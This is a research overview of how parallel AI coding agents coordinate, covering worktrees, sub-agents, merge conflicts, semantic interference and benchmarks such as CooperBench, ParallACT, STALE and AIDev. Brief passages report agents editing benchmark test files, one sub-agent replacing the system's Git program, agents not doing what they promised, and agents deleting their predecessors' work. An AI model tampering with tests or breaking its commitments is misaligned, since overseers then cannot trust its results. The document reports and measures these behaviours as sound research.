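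*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) compared two versions of a theorem-proving agent, each in its own worktree. The researchers still ran only one version at a time and erased the model's memory file before every run, so that neither version could pick up the other's notes.

### Sub-agents in one workspace

Coding agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of a task. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each system tried every task once with sub-agents and once without, for a total of 2,124 runs.

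The researchers read all 1,062 runs in which sub-agents were available and found 804 coordination failures across 650 of them. In 213 of these failures (26.5%), agents wrote to the same or related files without coordinating. In one case, Codex's main agent had written and built `test5.rs` when a sub-agent replaced it with a differently structured version. The main agent had to reconcile the two, though the program eventually passed its test. With worktrees, neither version would have overwritten the other, but the main agent would still have had to reconcile them at the merge.

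Another 54 failures (6.7%) involved a contaminated environment. In one case, two of Claude Code's sub-agents each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1` for their own test files, so one of them unknowingly continued with the other's files. In another case, a sub-agent replaced the system's copy of Git, and later checks ran the modified program. Separate containers would have prevented both problems, but worktrees would not have, because the temporary folder and the Git program are outside the repository.

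Li and colleagues attributed only 5 failures (0.6%) to agents that built connected modules without agreeing on an interface. In one case, a Kimi Code sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another sub-agent wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed the wrong function signatures, and the first combined test run had nine failures. Separate copies of the files would not have helped, because the agents disagreed about what the code should do.

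Such disagreements may be rare, but they can cause many failures. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), Codex rebuilt an interpreter for the Lua programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent, all in one shared workspace. A single agent working alone passed 76 tests that this team failed. Of these, 69 needed access to the interpreter's call stack, its record of which functions are running. Two of the libraries depended on this access, but no agent had provided it. The comparison used only one run of each kind, but the cause is clear enough. Separate worktrees would not have solved the problem, because they would not have assigned the missing work to any agent.

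A single agent can also break its own earlier work. Lyu and colleagues looked for edits that broke other features by changing code that every input passes through. These edits accounted for 15 of the 22 breaks they could explain in long multi-agent runs, and 15 of the 27 they could explain in single-agent runs. In one multi-agent run, the main agent added an error check that rejected valid import lines while it was rebuilding a compiler. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the fault. So when a working feature fails after an agent's edit, a supervisor can't assume that running agents in parallel caused the failure.

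Allowing sub-agents didn't reliably improve results in experiments by Li and colleagues. On 100 fairly small repairs to existing repositories, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. Sub-agents helped more on the 28 longest tasks. With them, Claude Code solved six tasks instead of two and Codex solved seven instead of six, while Kimi Code solved seven either way.

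Working in parallel usually didn't save time either. The average run took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that a system solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was faster in 102, and at least 20% faster in only 46. One of the faster runs rebuilt a text-extraction library in 468 seconds, compared with 734 without sub-agents. The main agent wrote the core algorithm while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks.

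Li and colleagues switched sub-agents on and off but didn't vary how separate the sub-agents' workspaces were, so these results don't measure the effect of isolation. Shared files and environments accounted for a third of the failures they recorded. Many of the others involved time, such as the 154 cases in which the main agent used up its time or other resources on too many parallel activities.

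### Worktrees compared with written rules

Two experiments tested isolation more directly. In both, a manager agent divided the work among several "engineer" agents, which either had their own worktrees or shared one folder and were told not to touch each other's files. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, found that engineers with their own worktrees did better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, found almost no difference.

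| Experiment | One agent | Shared folder with rules | Worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Geng and Neubig, research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Python libraries | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

For the libraries, agents wrote the missing code in the same 16 libraries, and each score is the average percentage of tests passed. For the research papers, agents wrote code to reproduce a paper's results, and a language model graded the code. Geng and Neubig used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Liu and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6.

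On the libraries, worktrees did slightly better in one comparison and slightly worse in the other, so the results don't show that worktrees help. The gain on research papers is larger, at 7.8 points. Geng and Neubig suggest this is because the papers come without a file structure, so the manager has to invent one, and it is harder to tell agents to stay out of each other's files when the files aren't known in advance.

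Worktrees also didn't make the work faster. In Geng and Neubig's experiments on the libraries, four engineers with worktrees took 1,583 seconds on average, more than twice as long as one agent (693 seconds). The engineers write code at the same time, but their changes enter the main branch one at a time. An engineer whose changes conflict with the main branch has to copy the latest version into its worktree, resolve the conflict and submit again.

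Liu and colleagues found that agents with worktrees did worst where the code was most interconnected. On repositories with few connections between the tasks, they scored 82.1%, compared with 77.7% for a single agent. On the most connected repositories, they scored 36.3%, compared with 59.5% for a single agent. In one library, four engineer agents worked on separate branches that all depended on `utils.py`. The manager discovered the conflict only at the merge, and one engineer had to redo its task.

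Their alternative, STORM, keeps all the agents in one folder and checks every edit before accepting it. The system records the version of each file that an agent reads. If another agent has changed any of those files since, STORM rejects the edit and shows the agent the current contents. STORM scored 82.5% overall and 70.9% on the most connected repositories. The comparison needs independent replication because Liu and colleagues designed STORM themselves, and their measure of how connected a repository is depends partly on how often the system rejected work. Still, the results suggest that agents can avoid overwriting each other's work without separate copies of the files.

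Anthropic advises giving parallel sessions tasks that touch different files, and doing tasks that share files one after another. Tasks that touch different files can still depend on each other, though. In STORM's runs with up to four engineers, 91% of the tasks involved only one file, yet half showed signs of depending on other work.

### How two correct changes produce a wrong price

*Claim Plane* (2026) points out that worktrees keep agents' edits apart but don't show whether two planned changes are compatible. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, illustrate this with a service that keeps prices in a database. Two agents start from the same code and can't see each other's work.

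Agent A adds a cache, which keeps a temporary copy of each price so that the program doesn't have to query the database every time. It changes `get_price` to check the cache first and `update_price`, the existing function for changing a price, to delete the cached copy. Agent B adds `bulk_update`, which changes many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change is correct on its own, because A's version has no bulk update and B's has no cache. Git merges them without a conflict because the edits are in different places.

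Suppose product x costs 100, and the merged program makes three calls:

| Call | Price in database | Price in cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_price("x")` | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| `bulk_update({"x": 80})` | 80 | 100 | none |
| `get_price("x")` | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last call should return 80 but returns the old price from the cache. Agent A's design works only if every function that changes a price also deletes the cached copy. Agent B could not have known this rule, because A had introduced it in another worktree.

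This is a semantic conflict, and some semantic conflicts are easier for a supervisor to find than others. If agent A had renamed a function that agent B still called, many compilers would have reported an error when building the merged program. The cache would cause no compiler error, because every function in the merged code exists and receives the right kind of data. Only a test that reads a price, runs a bulk update and reads the price again would reveal the fault, and neither agent had a reason to write one.

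STORM would probably have intervened if both agents had read the file containing these functions, because whichever agent wrote second would have been working from an outdated version. That agent would then have seen the other's change, but would still have had to realise that a bulk update must clear the cache.

### Testing the same patches alone and together

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. A patch is a set of code changes. In the "blind" condition, agents work on two tasks from the same version of the code without seeing each other's patches, and the researchers then merge the patches. They run one set of tests, covering both tasks, on each patch alone and on the merged code:

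interference = number of tests that fail on the merged code but pass with each patch alone

For example, suppose test 3 fails with patch A alone, test 7 fails with patch B alone, and tests 3, 7 and 9 fail after the merge. The interference is 1, because only test 9 fails after the merge but passes with each patch alone. Xia and colleagues test the same patches alone and together. Running the agents again for the merged version would have confused the comparison, since an agent may write a different patch each time.

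An early version of the procedure found interference where there was none. Xia and colleagues had tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but the merged code on both tasks' tests. If patch B by itself broke one of task A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited test files, which could keep the benchmark's own tests from running consistently. When the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran all the tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference in pairs of real tasks disappeared.

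A supervisor can easily mistake a fault in one agent's patch for a conflict between patches. If a test fails after a merge, running it on each agent's branch shows whether one of the patches broke it on its own. If one did, the supervisor needs to repair only that patch.

### From invented functions to real pull requests

In STALE's first set of tasks, an agent writes code that calls four invented helper functions. Meanwhile, a script changes zero to four of those functions by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing the type of value they return. When the script renamed functions or added required arguments, the number of failures in the agent's code always matched the number of changed functions.

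This shows that the test works, but it is weak evidence about ordinary programming, because the agent has to call all four functions and any change to one of them will almost certainly break its code. When the agent could see the finished changes before starting, its code had no failures from renames or new arguments and an average of 0.13 failures per run from changed return types.

The second set uses real changes to Django, a web framework. Xia and colleagues started with 685 merged pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. They kept 417 pairs whose changes both applied to the same earlier version of the code, merged without a textual conflict and had usable tests. Agents then wrote their own patches for the tasks in each pair. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, in a single failed test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced no interference in another 72 runs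 on the most strongly connected pairs.

Xia and colleagues suggest that developers and reviewers may already have made these changes compatible before merging them. The figure of 1 in 834 could be too low for other reasons. The selection excluded pairs with textual conflicts, which made up about 36% of one batch. A run counts only if both patches pass their own tasks' tests, and the researchers don't report how many runs met this condition. The tests also come from the original pull requests, so they may never run the two changes together. For example, tests written separately for the price cache and the bulk update could all pass on the faulty program.

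For the third set, the researchers chose 12 real Django functions and changed each in the same three ways, which gave 36 tasks. GPT-5.5, unaware of the change, wrote new code that called the function. It tried each task three times. In one task, a script renamed `phone2numeric`, which converts the letters in a phone number to digits. The agent wrote a function that removed spaces and hyphens and then called `phone2numeric` under its old name. Its code worked alone and merged cleanly, but failed afterwards because the old name no longer existed.

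Interference occurred in 105 of these 108 runs (97%), and each of the 12 functions failed in at least eight of its nine runs. The researchers had arranged for one change to break the other, as with the invented functions, so 97% is not an estimate of how often parallel agents interfere. The result shows that a current model writing code for a real project rarely avoids such a conflict by luck or caution.

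Neither 1 in 834 nor 105 in 108 can be used as q, the chance that two agents clash during a work cycle. Xia and colleagues say that measuring the rate in practice would require records of parallel agents' work before anyone reviews or repairs it. Their experiments also cover only two tasks at a time, so they can't detect failures that occur only when three or more changes are combined.

### What an accurate message can repair

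Xia and colleagues repeated the 108 constructed runs, this time giving the agent a short message describing the finished change, such as a function's new name. The merged code worked in 89 runs (82%). With the invented functions, a message of about 130 tokens (the units of text that models process) reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

The message helped more with some kinds of change than others. All 36 runs with a changed return type succeeded. With new required arguments, the agent sometimes edited the function, which created a textual conflict with the other patch. Among the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs were textual conflicts. For a supervisor, these are better than silent failures because Git reports them immediately.

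These messages were complete and accurate because the researchers generated them from the script that made the change. Agents that are still working can describe only their plans or unfinished code, and Xia and colleagues didn't test such messages. A supervisor can approximate the experiment by merging one agent's work, then telling the next agent what changed. But the second agent has to wait for the first, so some of the benefit of running them in parallel is lost.

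Isolation changes when the supervisor has to deal with interference. Agents in separate worktrees don't interrupt each other by overwriting files, so their neglect time should be closer to that of an agent working alone. But any disagreement about names, data formats or rules remains until the merge.

### Isolated agents with the same habits

Separate environments also don't make agents think differently. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that run experiments to improve the training of a small language model. In one test, the researchers removed all communication and shared files among six agents. Agents discovered the same first improvement, halving the batch size (the amount of data the model processes before each adjustment), within their first two experiments. About a third of the budget went on duplicated work. The repeated idea was a good one, so the result was waste rather than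 a shared error, but agents can also repeat a bad idea independently. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote their programs separately, and many still used the wrong circle.

When agents work on different tasks, a shared error can make their changes easier to merge. Suppose a database stores prices in cents, but two agents in separate containers both assume dollars. If one agent writes an invoice page and the other a sales report, the invoices and the report will match, but both will show prices 100 times too high. Tests the agents wrote could contain the same assumption. If only one agent had made the mistake, the invoices and the report would have differed, which might have alerted the supervisor.

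## Experiments on communication and turn-taking between coding agents

Two agents with separate copies of the code can send each other messages, or they can take turns, with the second agent starting from the first one's finished work. Researchers have compared these arrangements with giving both tasks to a single agent, using pairs of tasks chosen because they affect each other.

### Two agents against one

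In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 652 pairs of features for 12 open-source libraries. Both features in a pair are to be added to the same version of a library. The features are small, with about 52 changed lines on average. They confirmed that the features are compatible by writing code that contains them all, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of pairs.

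Each agent had one feature to implement and worked in its own container. The agents could message each other at any time, and every message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers then merged the two patches and ran both features' tests on the merged code. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
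|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, two agents succeeded 46% less often than one. The abstract gives an average loss of 30%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts.

On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable, because each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. If success instead required every pair of agents to avoid a clash, and each pair did so independently 68.6% of the time, the figures would be 32% and 10%. The observed rates lie between these two predictions, so they are compatible with interference that grows faster than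 the number of agents. But 46 tasks from only three sets are too few to establish how success changes with the number of agents.

These models date from 2025, but a newer one had the same difficulty. In *Relic* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 task pairs as a single agent and 13 as two agents. The Relic system, in which each of two agents owns a feature and neither is permanently in charge, completed 28 with the same model. A better system may therefore let two agents do about as well as one. *Relic* also excludes broken task pairs from its results on the full benchmark, so some of the original failures may have been due to the tasks rather than the agents.

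### Agreement on where to edit

Being able to send messages didn't help the agents in CooperBench. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messaging, and the average success rate across all five models was 17.1% with it and 17.6% without. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

Messages prevented some textual conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 20.4% of the time if they could communicate and 13.9% if they couldn't. When this merge failed, the researchers tried keeping both agents' lines, and then used a small model trained to resolve simple conflicts. These steps helped the pairs that couldn't communicate more, and the difference disappeared. Apparently, most of the conflicts that messages had prevented were easy to resolve anyway.

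In one case, two agents extended `groupby`, a function in the Jinja template library that sorts items into groups. One agent was adding an option to distinguish capital from lowercase letters, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words and agreed which lines to edit. The first agent correctly said that its option should be off by default. The second reported that the first agent's option was on by default, and neither noticed the discrepancy.

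Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can agree on where to edit but often don't agree on what the code should do. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included instructions to specify exact line ranges and prevent merge conflicts but much less guidance on agreeing on names, defaults or data formats.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42%, one agent had explained what code it planned to write, but the other worked as if that code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example because one didn't answer the other's question.

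A plan can fail without producing a merge conflict. In one pair from the Outlines library, agent A added two functions, `register_filter` and `unregister_filter`. Agent B rewrote a class in the same file and predicted that their changes would merge cleanly. Git reported no conflicts, but A's functions were missing from the merged code, and a test importing `register_filter` failed. Khatua and colleagues explain that B's rewrite covered the region where A had added its functions. Git would normally report such an overlap as a conflict, and they don't explain why it didn't here.

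Here, one agent's work had disappeared, whereas in the earlier price cache example both agents' code survived the merge and only the combination was wrong. A supervisor can catch this kind of loss by rerunning each agent's own tests on the merged code.

### Contradictory and complementary tasks

The CooperBench agents knew they had a partner. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also covers agents that work for different developers and don't know about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requirements from 11 repositories. One requirement in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming tasks. The researchers or GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other, and people checked every pair.

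The researchers call 85 of the pairs "contradictory", which is slightly misleading because one program can satisfy both requirements. But the natural solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, and the researchers kept a pair only if an ordinary merge of the two reference solutions failed.

For example, Ansible, a tool for automating computer administration, has a function called `isidentifier` that checks whether a string is a valid variable name. Two Claude agents changed it in parallel. One rewrote the body of the function to reject names with non-ASCII letters, such as "ž", and reserved words, such as `None`. The other added an option to the old body to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. Each patch passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict, and no automatic merge produced working code. The correct solution keeps the option and applies the stricter rules to each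 part of a dotted name.

The other 70 pairs are "complementary", meaning that the two reference solutions work together but neither alone passes the test of the combined behaviour. In one pair, from the vulnerability scanner Vuls, one agent has to recognise a type of network switch and record a standard name for its hardware. The other has to read that name and choose the matching software names.

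When two Claude agents worked on this pair without knowing about each other, the second wrote its own code to recognise the hardware. Its edits conflicted with the first agent's, and keeping both versions would have listed the hardware twice. When the agents knew about each other, their combined code passed.

### Success rates and token costs

Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs of requirements. Joint success means the final code satisfies both requirements. For parallel agents, the researchers tried three ways of merging the code and counted a success if any of them worked. Costs are token counts weighted roughly by price, relative to the cost of one agent given both requirements (1.00).

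| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| A manager with both requirements and two sub-agents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
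| Parallel, aware of each other but without messages | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with synchronisation points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with synchronisation points and separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, with messages and the other agent's requirement | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Lack of programming ability doesn't explain the 16%. In those runs, one side's patches passed their own tests 68% of the time and the other side's 92%. If these results were independent and merging never caused a failure, about 63% of the pairs would succeed, which is close to the success rate of one agent given both requirements.

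The researchers also let agents run the tests for their own requirement while they worked. On contradictory tasks, each side's patches passed that side's tests 98% of the time, but joint success was 38%. A single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%.

Telling agents about each other raised success slightly, though the difference could be due to chance. At synchronisation points, agents had to share their plans before starting, compare changes along the way and confirm their assumptions at the end. These exchanges worked best when each agent had its own inbox instead of a shared message file. But on contradictory tasks, the agents with inboxes succeeded only 32% of the time, at about twice the cost of agents unaware of each other.

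A single hand-off, in which the second agent could see the first agent's code but not its requirement, raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% while using almost the same number of tokens. Success on complementary tasks rose from 57% to 77%, though with only 35 pairs this difference could be due to chance. Giving each agent a second turn used considerably more tokens and didn't reliably improve the result.

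Dividing cost by success rate gives a rough cost per completed pair. On contradictory tasks, this is about 1.6 for one agent with both requirements, 2.2 for a hand-off and 7.3 for two unaware agents. These estimates assume that someone notices each failure and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

With a hand-off, two agents that each need 54 minutes finish in 108 minutes, instead of 54 if they worked in parallel. However, a supervisor with other independent tickets can give those to the idle agent. The coupled tickets still finish later, but the agents don't necessarily complete less work overall.

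### The same pattern with open-weight models

Mediratta and colleagues also tested the "Flash" versions of three open-weight models (GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.8), each in both Claude Code and Codex. These six configurations attempted all 155 pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: average success | Complementary: average success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 60% | 72% |
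| One agent after the other | 60% | 71% |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel, with messages | 24% | 66% |
| Parallel, with synchronisation points | 27% | 64% |

All six did much worse on contradictory tasks when the agents worked in parallel, with success rates between 12% and 26% for unaware agents. Hand-offs beat unaware parallel work in every configuration, on both kinds of task. The gap is therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude or its harness.

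On the 85 pairs that all seven configurations attempted, single open-weight agents on average solved more of the contradictory tasks than Opus 4.8 (72% compared with 62%) but fewer of the complementary ones (78% compared with 86%). The other 70 pairs were harder and lowered the open-weight averages in the table.

The order of a hand-off mattered for these models. Of the contradictory pairs, 60% succeeded when the agent with the SWE-Bench Pro requirement went first, and 46% when it went second. With Opus, the difference was 4 percentage points and could be due to chance. A supervisor who runs two coupled tickets in sequence may therefore need to consider which to run first.

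### What a merging model can repair

The success rates for parallel agents already include the effect of a merging model that resolves conflicts. For unaware Opus agents, simply combining the patches succeeded on 10% of contradictory tasks, a Git merge succeeded on 14%, and the merging model raised this to 16%. The merging model helped more when agents had synchronisation points and inboxes, raising success from 22% to 32%. For the open-weight models, it raised the success of unaware agents from 9% to 19%.

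Mediratta and colleagues conclude that repairing a merge afterwards recovers only a small part of the gap, but their evidence supports this only for a weak merging model. They used the one from CooperBench, which has half a billion parameters and was trained to resolve simple conflicts from a few surrounding lines. A stronger agent could read both requirements, inspect both patches and rewrite the combined code. It would have as much information as the single agent that solved 62% of the contradictory tasks, so it might do far better, though the supervisor would have to pay for a third agent.

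A model that only resolves textual conflicts can't help when incompatible patches merge without one. When parallel Opus agents failed on contradictory tasks, both patches worked on their own in 58% of cases, and nearly all of those cases produced a Git conflict. But in 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the patches merged successfully and then failed because the agents had chosen different names, function arguments or data formats.

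### Late messages and agreements that agents didn't carry out

Opus agents usually wrote useful messages. They discussed the code that affected both tasks in 88% of contradictory conversations and 76% of complementary ones. Most also sent a message before their first edit. But the agents had to check for messages themselves, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21% to 23% before they started editing.

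Delivering messages quickly may not be enough. CooperBench inserted each message into the recipient's next prompt, and success still didn't improve. An agent can also send a message too late. In ParallACT, more than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished.

In contrast, when Xia and colleagues gave agents an accurate description of a finished change before they started, 82% of the runs succeeded.

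Agreeing on a plan helped, but often wasn't enough. Opus agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of contradictory conversations, and those runs succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. But 61% of the runs with an agreement still produced a merge conflict. Both agents might implement the agreed design in the same function but choose different variable names, quotation marks or import orders, and Git would report a conflict even though the two versions were almost the same.

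In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code, so neither wrote the part they had agreed on. These agents needed to decide who would edit the code as well as what it should do.

When agents also received each other's requirements, they reached a concrete agreement in all 48 contradictory conversations that the researchers analysed, and in 85% they gave one agent ownership of the contested code. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. The researchers didn't assign owners at random, so some of this difference may be because easier tasks were also easier to divide.

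In 15% of the conversations, one agent implemented both requirements and the other withdrew. This can produce correct code, but it uses two agents where the supervisor could have assigned one from the start.

### Edit history and overwritten work

A hand-off avoids merging, but the second agent can still remove the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite when an agent deleted at least half of the lines its predecessor had added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks and 5% of those on complementary tasks. The first requirement worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one.

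Showing agents the edit history doubled the rate at which they overwrote each other's changes, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve those changes. When agents had several turns, they also restored code that the other had deleted in 39% of runs with the history, compared with 15% without it.

This may be because, in the transcripts, agents that saw from the change history who had made a change often compared it with their own requirement and treated it as a failed attempt at the same task. Agents without the history sometimes accepted the code as part of the program and extended it. The history also made it easy to restore an earlier version.

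The effect on joint success was smaller. When the second agent had the history, Opus's success after one hand-off fell from 54% to 50% on contradictory tasks and stayed at 77% on complementary ones. The second agent learned from its prompt that another agent had worked there, but not that the other agent had been solving a different problem. Not knowing the first ticket's requirements is a plausible cause of the overwrites. A supervisor could supply that ticket along with the history and ask the second agent to preserve the behaviour it requires, but Mediratta and colleagues didn't test this combination.

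### Whether coupled tasks should run in parallel

One response to these results is to avoid parallel work on coupled tasks. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. A planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that run at the same time, and merges a changed interface before the work that uses it. The paper acknowledges that this helps only if the planned boundaries are accurate and the agents stay within them.

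Mediratta and colleagues object that turn-taking becomes impractical in a large organisation, where each of 100 agents might have to wait for the other 99. They also consider it unrealistic to give one agent both requirements, because different developers write the requests and nobody collects them all before work begins. Parallel work is then unavoidable, and agents have to discover and resolve conflicts themselves.

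The objection about waiting is weaker if most tasks are independent. Suppose 100 tickets include ten coupled pairs, with no ticket in more than one pair. A scheduler could run 90 tickets at once and the remaining ten, one from each pair, afterwards, so no ticket would have to wait for the other 99. But somebody has to identify the ten pairs, which is difficult when the tickets belong to many people.

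Khatua and colleagues' recommendations, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, include verifiable agreements, regular checks of the combined code and training that rewards cooperation. In some successful CooperBench runs, agents divided the work, reserved particular lines or negotiated a single plan, which suggests that models already have some ability to coordinate. Merge conflicts occurred in 29% of the runs that began with a plan and 52% of the others, but some of that difference may be because easier tasks were easier to plan. Neither benchmark tested whether training improves coordination.

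Software could also enforce agreements between agents. *AECP* (2026) proposes recording agents' commitments and checking whether their code meets them. *Claim Plane* checks whether agents' intended changes can coexist before the agents write them. Such checks address broken commitments and overlapping edits, but agents still have to declare the right interface or change.

A supervisor with two tickets of their own has a strong reason to run them in sequence or use a single agent. Mediratta and colleagues treat the single agent as an unrealistic ideal, but this supervisor already has both requirements and can give them to one agent. The manager with two sub-agents also did fairly well with Opus, at 58% and 77%, though the open-weight versions averaged only 46% and 59%. But if other people's agents are changing the same repository, the supervisor can't put all the work in one queue, and better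 communication would still be useful.

### The cost of finding coupled tickets

Both benchmarks selected tasks that require coordination, so their failure rates don't measure how often parallel agents fail in everyday work. If 5% of a supervisor's ticket pairs resembled the contradictory tasks and the rest didn't interfere, running every pair in parallel would lower joint success by only about 2 percentage points (0.05 × 46) compared with giving each pair to one agent.

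Parallel work is a reasonable default for tickets with no apparent connection. If both tickets change the same behaviour, one agent can take both. If one ticket produces an interface that the other uses, the supervisor can run them in sequence. If a deadline requires both agents to start at once, naming one as the owner of the shared code reduces how much they have to negotiate.

Checking for connections also takes attention. Suppose again that 5% of pairs are coupled, and that repairing a failed combination takes 30 minutes. On contradictory tasks, a hand-off succeeded 38 percentage points more often than unaware parallel work. Checking each pair and using a hand-off for the coupled ones would save an average of 0.05 × 0.38 × 30 = 0.57 minutes of repair per pair, or about 34 seconds. A longer check would take more attention than it saves, unless the failure could go unnoticed and cause serious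 damage later.

On the same assumptions, checking all 45 pairs among ten tickets would save the supervisor about 26 minutes, but comparing them by hand would probably take longer. The supervisor could instead spend two minutes per ticket, or 20 minutes in total, listing the functions and data formats that the ticket will change or use, then let software compare the lists. This would save the supervisor time overall if the comparison found at least four fifths of the coupled pairs. Agents could also draft the lists. Some teams give this job to a planning agent, while others use file locks to stop agents from editing the same file at once.

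Shared files are a poor substitute for such lists. Every pair of Django changes that Xia and colleagues mined had at least one file in common, yet only one of 834 runs showed interference. A supervisor who scheduled the changes in each pair one after the other would have delayed a great deal of work for almost no benefit.

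## Merge conflicts in public repositories

Experiments such as ParallACT use tasks that are likely to clash, so they can't show how often ordinary tasks conflict. Public repositories give a more natural sample. Most of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. The results therefore come from models that are now more than a year old.

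### Agent pull requests that nobody merged

In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) started with 142,652 agent pull requests and could test 107,026 of them. For the rest, the repository or some of the commits were no longer available. They found textual conflicts in 29,609 of the tested pull requests, a rate of 27.67%.

The 27.67% rate covers only unmerged agent pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged pull requests because Git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolve before a merge. The remaining pull requests make up only 15% of AIDev. The 29,609 conflicts amount to 3.2% of the whole dataset, but the true share must be higher because some merged pull requests will have had conflicts too.

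The researchers' software tested each pull request by trying to merge the agent's latest version into the target branch (the one the changes are meant to join, usually the main branch) and recording whether Git reported a conflict. It used the target branch as it stood when the pull request was closed, or the current branch if the pull request was still open. The researchers downloaded the dataset in January 2026, so the open pull requests were at least five months old, and other people and agents had changed the code in that time.

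Reviewers rarely give a merge conflict as their reason for rejecting a pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests from Claude Code and found only one that failed because of merge conflicts. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, however, 26% of Claude Code's unmerged pull requests had a conflict. Many of these conflicts may therefore be a result of neglect rather than the reason the pull requests weren't merged. But maintainers often close pull requests without explanation, so conflicts could account for more rejections than the comments suggest.

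Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in no more than two files. A few very large conflicts raised the averages to 11 conflict regions (passages that Git couldn't combine) and 540 conflicting lines per pull request. The dataset contains 336,380 conflict regions.

Conflict rates differed considerably between agents, but the comparison is misleading. Maintainers merge most of Codex's pull requests, so the unmerged ones are an unusual minority. They merge fewer than half of Copilot's, so its unmerged group probably includes more work that they turned down for other reasons. The table combines the conflict rates with merge rates from Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*

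| Agent | Unmerged pull requests that conflict | Pull requests left unmerged | Estimated share of all pull requests that are unmerged and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Code | 26% | 41% | 11% |
| Devin | 23% | 46% | 11% |
| Cursor | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| Copilot | 15% | 57% | 9% |

Codex has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the last. The last column is only a rough estimate, because the merge rates come from repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and the conflict rates come from a much wider range of repositories. Even so, the published rates don't establish which agent causes the most conflicts, because Codex's rank changes so much between the columns and because the agents work in different repositories and on different tasks.

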